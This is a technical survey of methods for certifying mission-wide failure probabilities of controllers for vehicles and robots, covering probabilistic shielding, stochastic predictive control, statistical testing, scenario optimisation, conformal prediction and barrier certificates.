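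The thresholds cover any failure after the first accepted input, because it occurs either directly after an accepted input or while the backup is in control following one. They don't cover the risk that the backup fails before that point. Suppose the backup has a 0.0009 chance of failing at the start of a mission, before the vehicle reaches a state where the task controller can take over. If the thresholds add up to 0.001, the total risk can be almost 0.0019. The paper's theorem requires only that the backup's initial risk be below ε, which isn't enough. The thresholds should add up to ε minus that risk.

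When the probabilities are known, the check at each step is exact. If RECREG has to estimate them from experience, it needs a number of visits to each state-input pair that grows with (H/δ)², where H is the number of steps within which a dangerous input shows its effect. For the delivery vehicle, with δ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ and H = 10, this is about 10¹⁷ visits, and other factors increase it further. A third version learns the failure probabilities directly, without a model, but its guarantee applies only once the estimates have converged.

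Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with probabilistic shielding when both had a correct model.

| Task | Required safety | Shielding: reward | Shielding: safe runs | RECREG: reward | RECREG: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −26.0 | 99.0% | −21.4 | 95.1% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 0.93 | 97.8% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 19.0 | 98.5% | 26.3 | 99.7% |
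| Small Pacman | 99% | 0.966 | 99.3% | 0.995 | 99.7% |

RECREG earned more reward in every task, even though the best shielded controller should in theory do at least as well. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to harder training, because a shielded controller has to choose a level for every possible next state as well as an input. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one task, by no more than the reported uncertainty.

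### Feasibility on average

Shielding requires a table of states, whereas predictive controllers usually work with continuous states. In *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, Wang and Gros (2021) studied how such a controller can satisfy a joint chance constraint over a whole mission. Recursive feasibility means that if the controller can find an acceptable plan now, it will also find one at every later step.

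If every new plan must be safe with probability 1 − ε from the current state, recursive feasibility cannot be guaranteed under unbounded noise. In the wet road example, the vehicle starts with an acceptable plan, but 10% of the time it reaches a state from which no plan is 99.9% safe.

Wang and Gros prove that the safety probability is preserved on average. Suppose a fixed plan is safe for the whole mission with probability 1 − ε. At a later step t, each mission that is still safe has some probability of staying safe to the end, and a mission that has already failed has probability zero. The average over all missions is still 1 − ε, though some missions will have a lower probability than that and others a higher one.

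The controller therefore compares each new plan with the previous one instead of with a fixed limit. It works out how likely the old plan is to stay safe from the current state, and accepts a new plan whose probability is at least θ_t times as high, where θ_t is at most 1. The old plan always passes this test, so the controller always has an acceptable plan. If the first plan is safe with probability S_0, then

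P(safe mission) ≥ S_0 · θ_1 · … · θ_{T−1}

because each change of plan keeps at least a fraction θ_t of the safety probability in every state, and hence on average.

In a simulation with 11 steps, S_0 = 0.98 and every θ_t = 0.99, the formula guarantees that a mission is safe with a probability of at least 88.6%. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% were safe. Wang and Gros attribute the difference to the cautious way their method turns random samples into constraints.

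On long missions, the comparison must be extremely precise. If the delivery vehicle's first plan has a failure probability of 0.0005, changes of plan can use the other 0.0005, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ for each of 36,000 steps. Wang and Gros estimate the old plan's safety by simulation, and detecting a difference that small would take trillions of simulated runs at every step. In their follow-up paper, *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022), they wrote that they knew of no stochastic predictive controller that rigorously guaranteed a mission-wide constraint.

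#### Checking constraints on a prediction

Another way to keep a plan available is to ignore the latest measurement when checking safety. Schießl, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints*, build on a method of this kind for linear systems. They split the state into two parts:

x_t = z_t + e_t

The prediction z_t evolves without random disturbances, and the error e_t contains their effects. A fixed feedback rule controls the error, so engineers can compute the error's distribution before the mission and derive a safety margin for each step. The planner keeps z_t outside these margins. It uses the measured state x_t only to reduce the cost.

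A gust changes e_t but not z_t, so the rest of the old plan, plus one final step prepared in advance, is always acceptable. The chance constraint also holds at every step if we calculate the probability over all the gusts that could have occurred since the start. But if a gust has just pushed the vehicle towards a wall, the risk at the next step may be far above δ_t.

These are individual constraints, so a guarantee for the whole mission still requires the union bound. Schießl and colleagues also allow constraints that limit the severity of violations. For example, a limit on the average offset in the worst 1% of cases accounts for how far the vehicle goes outside its lane, which an ordinary chance constraint does not.

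### Probabilistic invariance

A robust invariant set turns an unlimited guarantee into a check of a single step. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, transfer the idea from states to probabilities. Let F(x) be the probability of staying safe for a long period that starts in state x. Software estimates F in advance, by simulation or by dynamic programming. While the vehicle is running, each input has to satisfy

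expected rate of change of F ≥ −α·(F − (1 − ε))

where α is a positive constant. If F is above 1 − ε, it may fall on average, but more and more slowly as it approaches that value. If F is below 1 − ε, it has to rise on average. For many vehicles and robots the input enters the dynamics linearly, and the condition is then a linear constraint on the input, which a computer can check very quickly. The input itself can come from any neural network, with a filter that corrects it where necessary.

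Wang and colleagues prove that if F starts above 1 − ε and the condition always holds, the average of F never falls below 1 − ε. This is because whenever the average is at or below 1 − ε, the condition implies that it cannot be falling.

This is weaker than a guarantee for the mission. Suppose F covers the next ten seconds and ε is 0.001. Then at every moment, the vehicle has a 99.9% chance of being safe for the next ten seconds, averaged over the states it might be in. But an hour-long mission contains 360 such periods, so the union bound on its failure probability is 36%. Extending F to the end of the mission removes this problem, but the average at a later moment can still include vehicles that left the safe set earlier and came back.

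The theorem also assumes that a suitable input always exists. After a strong gust, F may be so low that no input can make it rise fast enough. Wang and Gros's rule avoids this problem because it compares the new plan only with what the old plan can still achieve.

### The incentive to use up permitted failures

Carrying unused budget forward can lead a controller to take more risk towards the end of a mission. Suppose the delivery vehicle has used only a tenth of its budget when 1,000 steps remain. It can then take a risk of 9 × 10⁻⁷ per step, 32 times the equal share. The mission still meets its budget, but the operator may not want the vehicle to take the extra risk.

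An optimiser may even fail on purpose. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, showed how this happens when they worked out the best controller under a joint chance constraint. They add one bit to the state, which records whether the run has been safe so far, and minimise

average cost − λ · P(safe run)

The number λ acts as a reward for a safe run, and a search finds the smallest value that gives the required safety. If the cost of every safe option exceeds the reward, the best choice may be a low-cost option that fails. After a run fails, the reward is lost and only cost matters, so the objective gives no incentive to return to the safe set.

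The best controller picks one of two fixed controllers at random before the run. Suppose a safe mission must also end with a delivery, and one controller achieves this in 99.95% of missions while the other saves energy by never leaving the depot. The optimiser could use the second controller for about one mission in 2,000. The total failure rate would then be exactly 0.1%, and half of the failures would come from deliberately using the controller that never delivers.

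The 2026 proposal by Schmid and colleagues, mentioned earlier, counts only the cost of safe runs. A simple version of this would create a new problem, because the controller could avoid the cost of an expensive detour by crashing. They therefore give every run a weight a between 0 and 1, which the optimisation also chooses:

minimise the average of a × cost, with the average of a × (1 if the run is safe, 0 if not) at least 1 − ε

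The best weights are zero for all failed runs and for safe runs above a certain cost. Crashing a run that would exceed that cost then doesn't lower the weighted cost, because the run would have zero weight anyway. To apply the weights, the controller has to track the cost so far as well as the vehicle's state.

Schmid and colleagues tested the method on the delivery robot. It had 15 steps to get past obstacles to its target, with a required success rate of 60%. Cost was the total speed the robot used. The table shows the average cost over 1,000 runs on each course.

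| Course | Successful runs, standard method | Successful runs, new method | Failed runs, standard method | Failed runs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.4 | 16.2 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Narrow slit | 16.2 | 14.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Zigzag | 13.3 | 12.6 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Balls | 9.2 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Under the standard method, failed runs had very low cost because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. Under the new method, failures happened while the robot was trying to take a short route past an obstacle. Attempting these routes lowered the cost of successful runs by between 1% and 24%, although the average cost over all runs rose on every course. On the narrow-slit course, allowing the standard method more failures only increased the number of runs in which the robot gave up, and did not lower the cost of its successful runs.

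The gains depended on solving the problem almost exactly. Dynamic programming on a grid took about a minute and a half for each value of λ, but the grid soon becomes too large as state variables are added. Reinforcement learning can handle larger systems, but it took 91 to 132 minutes here, and on three of the four courses its successful runs had slightly worse objective values than those of the standard method.

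The new method still takes a riskier route when that route has a lower cost and the failure budget allows it. On a course with a slit through the obstacle, raising the success rate from 64% to 96% increased the cost of successful runs by only 16%, which many operators would accept. With a failure budget of 0.001, there is much less to gain from giving up, because abandoning one mission in 1,000 at random reduces the average cost by at most 0.1%. An optimiser will still make that saving unless the objective includes a penalty for failure.

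## Guarantees from sampled runs

Probabilistic shielding requires the probability of every event that affects safety, and nobody knows all of these probabilities for a vehicle in real traffic. Engineers can instead run the finished vehicle many times, count the failures, and estimate the failure probability. This estimate uses only the outcome of each run, so the method works for a neural network of any size.

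### Runs without a failure

Suppose a vehicle has an unknown probability p of failing on each mission. If missions are independent, N of them in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. For an unsafe vehicle, meaning one with p above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^N. To pass such a vehicle with probability at most β, engineers need (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.001 and 99% confidence, N is 4,603. One vehicle driving day and night would take just over six months to complete that many one-hour missions.

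Reducing the failure budget adds far more missions than raising the confidence. Going from 99% to 99.9999% confidence triples the number of missions required, to 13,809, while cutting ε to a tenth multiplies it by ten. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in a billion hours would take about 4.6 billion hours without a failure.

The 99% means that at most 1% of unsafe vehicles pass the test, not that 99% of the vehicles that pass are safe. If a factory built only unsafe vehicles, every vehicle that passed would be unsafe.

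### Allowing a few failures

Requiring zero failures also rejects many safe vehicles. A vehicle that fails once in 2,000 missions, half the permitted rate, has only a 10% chance of completing 4,603 missions without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a vehicle must fail no more than about once in 44,000 missions.

A longer test can tolerate some failures. If k of N runs fail, the upper bound on the failure probability is the largest q for which

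Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^{N−i} ≥ β

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N, so the left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures when the true rate is q. Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, apply it to robots and note that no method can improve on it without adding its own randomness. Setting k = 0 gives the count above. A single failure in 4,603 missions raises the bound from 0.001 to 0.00144.

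The table shows how many missions the delivery vehicle needs if the engineers decide in advance to tolerate some failures.

| Failures tolerated | Missions needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | about 6,640 | 16% | 62% |
| 5 | about 13,100 | 36% | 95% |
| 10 | about 20,100 | 57% | 99.7% |

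The engineers must set the number of missions before they start. Suppose they plan for 4,603, see one failure, and then extend the test to 6,640. An unsafe vehicle now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing may be close to 2% instead of 1%.

### Testing whole missions or single steps

A whole-mission test needs no union bound over time, because its outcome is already the event the operator cares about, a failure at any of the 36,000 steps. This holds however the steps within a mission depend on one another.

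Testing each step separately would require about 540 million missions, more than 100,000 times as many as testing whole missions. Each mission provides one sample of each step, and each step's share of the failure budget is only one in 36 million. The confidence must also hold for all 36,000 steps together, so β/T replaces β in the no-failure formula.

The engineers cannot treat each step as a separate sample, because the formula requires independent samples and steps from the same mission share the same weather, load and road. Ten hours of driving on a dry day produce 360,000 steps but almost no information about ice. If the steps were independent, the 166 million in 4,605 missions would be enough to certify a risk of one in 36 million per step, but pooling them would still not reduce the driving time.

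Whole test missions must also be independent of one another and resemble the vehicle's later missions. The result is an average over the starting states in the test, so the failure probability can be higher than the result for missions that start at a depot with a wet ramp. The result also applies only to one-hour missions with one version of the controller, so engineers have to repeat the tests if they retrain the network.

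### Simulated runs and choosing the best controller

Few teams can drive for six months after every software update, so teams test in simulation. Vincent and colleagues' bounds apply to any simulator that can produce independent runs, including those that model contact and friction and have no usable equations. Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator matches reality exactly, but acknowledge that this never quite holds. If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most a known amount, adding that amount to the bound restores the guarantee. For the delivery vehicle, an allowance of 0.001 for this difference would use up the entire budget.

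They checked the failure test on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's body had to have at least a 70% chance of staying within a range of heights for a whole run, and the test could wrongly accept a command sequence at most 20% of the time. They generated 20 random command sequences and tested each one 1,000 times, with ten new runs per test. Each sequence that missed the 70% requirement passed less than 20% of its tests. These levels are far looser than the delivery vehicle's, but the formula is the same.

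Choosing the best of several controllers requires a correction. Imagine 100 identical controllers, each with its own simulated runs. The one with the lowest bound only had the luckiest runs, so its bound is probably too low. If engineers test m controllers separately and keep the one with the lowest bound, each test needs an error probability of

1 − (1 − β)^{1/m}

For 20 candidate controllers and β = 0.01, the delivery vehicle's engineers would need about 7,600 clean missions per candidate. With only 4,603 each, the chance of a false certificate could be as high as 18%.

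Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain density and friction. They prepared 20 plans, simulated each one 30 times, and chose the plan with the lowest bound on a measure of cost. The bound was supposed to be wrong at most 20% of the time. Over 500 repetitions, it met this limit only when they applied the correction.

### The scenario approach

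So far the runs only test a finished controller. The scenario approach also uses them to choose one. Let θ stand for the d numbers that engineers can tune. They draw N independent samples, called scenarios, each of which can contain all the disturbances of a whole mission, and solve

minimise cost(θ), subject to the mission being safe in every one of the N scenarios

*On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) places scenario design between worst-case design and design under a chance constraint. The controller is designed to be safe in all N sampled scenarios, so its safety in them is not by itself evidence that it will be safe in a new one.

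The guarantee depends on how few scenarios determine the solution. Suppose the engineers record N missions and draw the narrowest corridor that contains all of the vehicle's sideways errors. The corridor has two tunable numbers, its left and right edges, and the most extreme mission on each side sets them. A new mission leaves the corridor only if it goes further left or further right than all the earlier ones. At most two of the N + 1 missions can go further than all the others on one side, and each mission is equally likely to be the newest, so the probability of leaving the corridor is on average at most 2/(N + 1).

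The same reasoning works for any convex problem, because at most d scenarios can affect its solution. The average failure probability is then at most d/(N + 1). A stronger result limits how often the data are misleading:

P_data(failure probability > ε) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^{N−i}

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that this is exact for problems in which exactly d scenarios always determine the solution. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) gives the full distribution of the failure probability v in that case, with a density proportional to v^{d−1}(1 − v)^{N−d}. This distribution shifts towards higher failure probabilities with more parameters and towards lower ones with more samples.

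The sum is also the Clopper–Pearson sum with k = d − 1, so each additional parameter requires as much extra data as tolerating one more failure. With ε = 0.001 and 99% confidence, one parameter needs 4,603 missions, two need about 6,640, and six need about 13,100. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses a simpler condition that is always sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

For six parameters, this gives about 21,200 missions, roughly 60% more than necessary. With 10,000 parameters, even the exact sum would require about ten million missions, and a neural network doesn't satisfy the convexity assumption anyway.

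#### Counting the scenarios that matter

Often far fewer than d scenarios determine the solution. In the "wait-and-judge" version of the theory, engineers count these scenarios afterwards and base the bound on that count. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) provides software that does this for several classes of convex problem. For a controller with 100 tunable numbers, the older formula requires about 125,000 missions to certify ε = 0.001 at 99% confidence. If only five scenarios turn out to determine the solution, about 17,000 missions are enough. However, engineers learn the value of ε only after solving the problem.

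Without convexity, a scenario can affect the solution even when the controller stays well within that scenario's safety limits. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) explains that engineers then cannot calculate a sufficient sample size in advance. Counting the scenarios that affect the solution can also take time exponential in N.

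Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, avoid this count by controlling which scenarios the training uses. Their method works with any training algorithm, including one for neural networks:

1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training set.
2. Test the controller on every scenario outside the training set.
3. If it fails in any of them, move the worst one into the training set, retrain, and return to step 2.
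4. Stop when it is safe in all the remaining scenarios.

The bound uses the same formula as wait-and-judge and depends on how many scenarios end up in the training set. The remaining scenarios serve as a test, although they are also used to decide when to stop. For the delivery vehicle, a training set of five would again require about 17,000 scenarios in total. A training set of 1,000 would require more than a million, because the bound is never lower than the fraction of scenarios used for training. The scenarios must also be recordings of disturbances that engineers can replay in a simulator, because a retrained controller would drive the same mission differently.

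Paccagnan and colleagues compared the method with two that set data aside. The task was to draw a region that would contain the final state of an oscillating system with a random start, using 2,000 samples and 99% confidence. Their bound on the probability of ending outside the region averaged 3.4%. Their typical region had an area of 0.36, compared with 0.41 for the other methods at the same or a looser bound. The comparison gave the other methods an advantage by using the best of nine data splits for each. Correcting for that choice would have reduced their confidence to 91%. The region covers only the final state, so the same bound for a whole run would need samples of whole runs.

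#### Scenarios inside a predictive controller

A predictive controller can solve a scenario problem each time it plans. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013) showed that the number of samples does not need to grow with the length of the plan, because the guarantee for the running system depends only on the constraint on the next state. This saves computation, but the guarantee is again per step.

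*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* takes its scenarios from the controller's recent prediction errors. Neighbouring errors are correlated, so the method stores only errors that are far enough apart to be independent. It builds each scenario by drawing a separate stored error for every step of the plan.

The failure probability in its theorem covers only new draws from the stored errors, so a gust stronger than any in the store has probability zero. Drawing each error separately also breaks up gusts that last several steps, which can make the total error look much smaller than it is, as the drift calculations showed.

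Engineers can also use sampled states as scenarios instead of missions. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) checks certificates similar to barrier functions at sampled states. This scales better than a full proof, but the certificate may be wrong in a small set of states.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin for the next one. The "split" version keeps the calibration runs separate from the data used for training. It has three steps:

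1. Choose a score that is larger when a run goes worse, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual position of a pedestrian.
2. Calculate the score for each of N calibration runs and sort the results from smallest to largest.
3. Let C be the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

The score of a new run is then at most C with probability at least 1 − ε, which is called coverage. With 99 calibration runs and ε = 5%, C is the 95th smallest score.

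The proof uses the record argument again. If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest (N + 1)(1 − ε) with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the predictor, though a poor predictor will produce a large C.

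The position in step 3 cannot exceed N, so the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 runs. That is 19 runs for ε = 5% and 999 for the delivery vehicle's ε = 0.001.

The no-failure test required 4,603 runs for the same ε because it also guarantees 99% confidence. Conformal coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 999 runs, C is the largest score in the data, and there is a 37% chance that the true probability of exceeding it is above 0.001. Paccagnan and colleagues describe a version with a stated confidence level, which requires (1 − ε)^N ≤ β when C is the largest score. This again gives a minimum of 4,603 runs.

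### One score for the whole run

A prediction usually covers many time steps, and a planner needs a margin for each. The older approach applies conformal prediction separately to each step and combines the results with the union bound. For T = 20 steps and ε = 5%, each step gets a 0.25% share of ε, which requires at least 399 calibration runs. Using a single score for the whole run requires only 19. For the delivery vehicle's hour, the older approach requires almost 36 million runs and the single score requires 999.

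Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, use the largest weighted error as the score:

R = max(a_1·R_1, …, a_T·R_T)

R_t is the prediction error at step t, and a_t is its weight. If R is at most C, every error R_t is at most C/a_t. One application of conformal prediction therefore gives a margin for every step, and the margins all hold at once with probability at least 1 − ε.

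The weights matter because predictions get worse further ahead. Suppose the error is typically ten centimetres at the first step and a metre at the last. With equal weights, the last step would determine the score, and the first step would also get a margin of more than a metre. Weighting the first step ten times as heavily makes its margin a tenth of the size. Like risk allocation, choosing the weights sets the margin at each step, but it doesn't require a separate failure probability for each one.

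Cleaveland and colleagues learn the weights from one part of the calibration data. They choose non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimize the score's (1 − ε) quantile, the level that a share 1 − ε of the scores stay below. The exact problem needs a yes-or-no variable for every run and time step to identify the largest error. Dropping these variables makes the problem easier to solve, and they prove that it leaves the best achievable value unchanged. The rest of the calibration data then determine C. Using the same runs for both the weights and C would invalidate the guarantee, because the weights would fit those runs better than new ones.

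They tested the method on simulated pedestrians and on a simulated F-16 fighter jet pulling up to avoid hitting the ground. One neural network predicted each pedestrian's position for the next 2.5 seconds, and another predicted the jet's altitude over the same period. They set ε to 5%. The table gives averages over 100 random divisions of the data.

| | Pedestrians | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 20 | 25 |
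| Calibration runs | 646 | 1,000 |
| Runs used to learn the weights | 50 | 100, 200 or 400 |
| Runs entirely within the margins, one weighted score | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Runs entirely within the margins, union bound | 99.5% | 99.3% |

With the union bound, about 0.6% of pedestrian runs left the margins, roughly a ninth of the budget. The single score used nearly the whole budget and produced smaller margins in both tests. The improvement was larger for pedestrians, whose prediction errors had a longer tail. The union bound depends on the 99.75% quantile of each step's error, which is much higher than the 95% quantile in a long-tailed distribution. Using more runs to learn the weights made the F-16's margins slightly smaller but left fewer runs for calibration, so coverage varied more between trials.

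The guarantee covers a single 2.5-second prediction. The delivery vehicle's hour contains 1,440 such periods, and dividing its failure budget among them would require about 1.44 million calibration runs. A single score for the whole mission would avoid this division, but it would have to be computed from complete missions with the controller in the loop, because pedestrians react when the vehicle brakes or swerves.

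### Proof over images, samples over starting states

A full worst-case proof is very difficult for a controller that steers by camera, because nobody has equations that turn a vehicle's position into an image. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine a proof with sampling in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*. They train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce the camera image from a given state x and a list z of ten numbers that represent lighting, road texture and other visual variation.

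The method applies reachability analysis to each sampled starting state separately, over a fixed number of steps and for all permitted values of z. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, that start counts as verified. If V of N random starts are verified, then with confidence 1 − β,

P(safe run from a random start) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/β) / (2N))

Like the guarantee for a car of unknown mass, this one combines a probability with a worst case, and it is cautious because z can change at every step. The method assumes that the vehicle's dynamics are known and have no random disturbances, so a gust of wind could cause a failure that the guarantee doesn't cover.

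Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states and 95% confidence. The square-root term is then about 0.03, so the guarantee can't exceed 97% even if the software verifies every start. In that case, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives 99.85% at the same confidence. To certify ε = 0.001 when every start is verified, the square-root formula needs 1.8 million starts, while the Clopper–Pearson bound needs 2,995.

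The tests covered a simulated taxiing aircraft, a simulated car, a simulated drone and a real one-tenth-scale model car in a miniature city. Ma and colleagues also trained the controllers to be easier to verify, focusing on the starting states where the reachable set grew fastest and gradually increasing the number of steps. These controllers had higher guaranteed safety probabilities than those from three earlier methods. One of those methods could not train a drone controller, because it requires a proof over every possible input image.

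The guarantee holds only if the generator can produce a nearly identical copy of every real image from some value of z. Ma and colleagues tested this by searching for the best z for each image in a separate test set, and the average error fell quickly as they added dimensions to z. A low average is encouraging, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all possible images, including those a test set is likely to miss. The images were also tiny, at 8 by 16 grey pixels for the cars and aircraft and 64 by 64 for the drone.

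## Bounds computed from a model, including runs with no end

Engineers who have equations for the vehicle and a distribution for the disturbances can calculate a bound on the failure probability of a whole run instead of testing whole missions. They don't have to divide the failure budget among the steps, and some of these bounds hold however long the run lasts.

### Model checking an abstraction

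Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system with finitely many states is to reach a bad one. Position and speed can take infinitely many values, so Bacci and Parker group the states into boxes and analyse the resulting finite system, called an abstraction. Their software, MOSAIC, handles networks that choose from a short list of actions, such as pushing a cart left or right. The machine being controlled follows known equations, and the randomness comes from faults, such as the 20% chance in their experiments that an action would happen twice.

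MOSAIC builds the abstraction in three steps:

1. It bounds the network's output over a whole box. If the bounds leave the choice of action open, it cuts the box in half and tries again, until the network picks a single action throughout each piece.
2. For each piece and each possible fault, it computes a box that contains every possible next state.
3. It continues from the new boxes up to the horizon. Any box that touches an unsafe state counts as a failure.

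Let p_k(b) be the bound on the probability of failing within k steps from box b. It is 1 if b contains an unsafe state. Otherwise p_0(b) is 0, and

p_k(b) = the maximum over the pieces j of b of Σ P(b, j, b′)·p_{k−1}(b′)

where the sum runs over the possible next boxes b′. The sum averages over the faults. The maximum is a worst case, because the abstraction does not record which piece of the box the vehicle is in. Suppose a fault leads to a 10% risk from one piece of a box and a 30% risk from the other, and there is no risk without a fault. The pieces then have risks of 2% and 6%, so the whole box gets 6%. Splitting the box lets the first piece keep its 2%, which is how MOSAIC refines its results.

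The calculation follows each run only to its first failure, so it counts a long excursion from the safe set only once. But the boxes still grow, as they do in ordinary reachability analysis. Bacci and Parker reached a horizon of seven steps for a pendulum with two state variables and a cart-pole with four. The pendulum's abstraction had about 160,000 states, rising to 225,000 after refinement, and took about 50 minutes. For the delivery vehicle, seven steps would be 0.7 seconds.

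### Unlimited time for discrete systems

If the state variables are whole numbers within fixed limits, software can calculate the probability of ever failing. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by their answers to yes-or-no conditions such as "x + y ≤ 1". They start with a single condition, whether the state is unsafe, and add others only when needed:

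1. Compute the highest probability of ever failing in the abstraction. If it is within the permitted limit, the network is safe.
2. Otherwise, collect paths to failure until their combined probability exceeds the limit, and check whether they are real. The system or the network may rule a path out. The paths may also start from different states, so that no single start has the combined risk.
3. If the alarm is false, add a condition that separates the states the abstraction had wrongly merged, and return to step 1.

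The team tested 32 combinations of a network and a task, such as stacking blocks that sometimes fall. With limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, the software bounded the failure probability to within five percentage points in 16 cases. In ten of these, the network failed at least 95% of the time. The safest of the other six failed between 17% and 19% of the time, and computing that range took about two hours. General-purpose model checkers solved only one of the 32 cases. The method can therefore identify a bad network, but these tests did not come close to verifying a failure budget of 0.001.

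### One certificate for the whole run

A certificate replaces the list of states with a single function B that measures danger. Low values are good, the reverse of the barrier functions described earlier. B has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state;
- from every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + c.

The failure probability over the whole run then has a simple bound:

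P(failure within T steps) ≤ B(x_0) + cT

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, credit this result to a 1967 book by Harold Kushner.

The proof treats each run as frozen at its first unsafe state. In one step, the average of B over all runs rises by at most c, because the third condition limits the average rise to c for runs that are still safe, and B doesn't change on frozen runs. After T steps, the average is therefore at most B(x_0) + cT. B is at least 1 on every failed run and at least 0 on the others, so the share of failed runs can't exceed this average.

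The proof allows the disturbance to depend on the current state, but not on earlier events that the state leaves out.

#### A vehicle in a crosswind

The earlier controller, which removes a tenth of the sideways offset e at each step, now faces independent gusts with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The vehicle starts at e = 0 and fails if |e| reaches r. The simplest certificate is B(e) = e²/r², which is 1 at the edge of the lane. Its expected next value is (0.81e² + σ²)/r², which is at most B(e) + σ²/r². So c is σ²/r², and the bound over the hour's 36,000 steps is 36,000·σ²/r².

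Another choice of B gives a far better result if the gusts follow a bell curve.

| Certificate B(e) | What engineers must know about the gusts | c | r needed for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e²/r² | Their variance | σ²/r² | 6,000σ |
| exp(0.08·(e² − r²)/σ²) | That they follow a bell curve | 0.154·exp(−0.08·r²/σ²) | 14σ |

If σ is one centimetre, the vehicle needs 60 metres on either side with the first certificate and 14 centimetres with the second. The exponential certificate works better because it stays close to zero over most of the lane and rises steeply near the edge, so an ordinary gust in the middle adds almost nothing to the average.

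The union bound gives about 12.7σ here, slightly better than either certificate, because the exact distribution of the offset is easy to calculate. That distribution is usually hard to calculate with a neural network in the loop, but a certificate requires only the distribution of one step at a time.

### Removing the horizon

The cT term grows steadily, and *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* counts this linear loss of safety among the drawbacks of such certificates. If c is zero, the term disappears:

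P(ever failing) ≤ B(x_0)

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which applies to any non-negative supermartingale, meaning a non-negative quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. The inequality follows from the proof above because if B(x_0) bounds the probability of failure within T steps for every T, it also bounds the probability of ever failing.

Suppose the disturbance comes from the steering instead of the wind, and its effect is proportional to the offset:

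e_{t+1} = (0.9 + d_t)·e_t

Let d_t follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3. The expected value of e² then falls by 10% per step, since 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, and B(e) = e²/r² satisfies the condition with c = 0. If the lane extends one metre to each side of the vehicle's line, a vehicle that starts three centimetres off the line has at most a 0.09% chance of ever leaving the lane, even though the noise is unbounded.

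If the crosswind is normally distributed, the vehicle is certain to leave its lane eventually. By Ville's inequality, B must then be at least 1 at every starting state, so no such certificate gives a useful bound.

### A worst-case check inside the probabilistic proof

The third condition averages over disturbances instead of taking the worst one, but it must still hold at every safe state. A violation at one state in a million can invalidate the bound, because that state might be at the depot gate, which every mission passes through. Engineers therefore need a proof over a continuous region, as they do for worst-case barrier functions.

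*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) builds this check into the training of a neural certificate. The method applies to machines that move in continuous time under random noise and have a goal to reach. Rescaled to match the conditions above, B must be at most ε at every start and at least 1 at unsafe states, and it must fall on average at every state that is neither unsafe nor in the goal. The machine then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee sets no time limit for reaching the goal and doesn't cover what happens afterward.

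The software divides the region into cells and computes guaranteed bounds on B, and on its average rate of change, over each cell. The training loss sums the amounts by which these bounds violate the conditions. If the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold throughout the region, so no separate verifier is needed. During training, the software splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

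The table gives average results for systems of the same type, with noise proportional to the state and a required success probability of 95%.

| State variables | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

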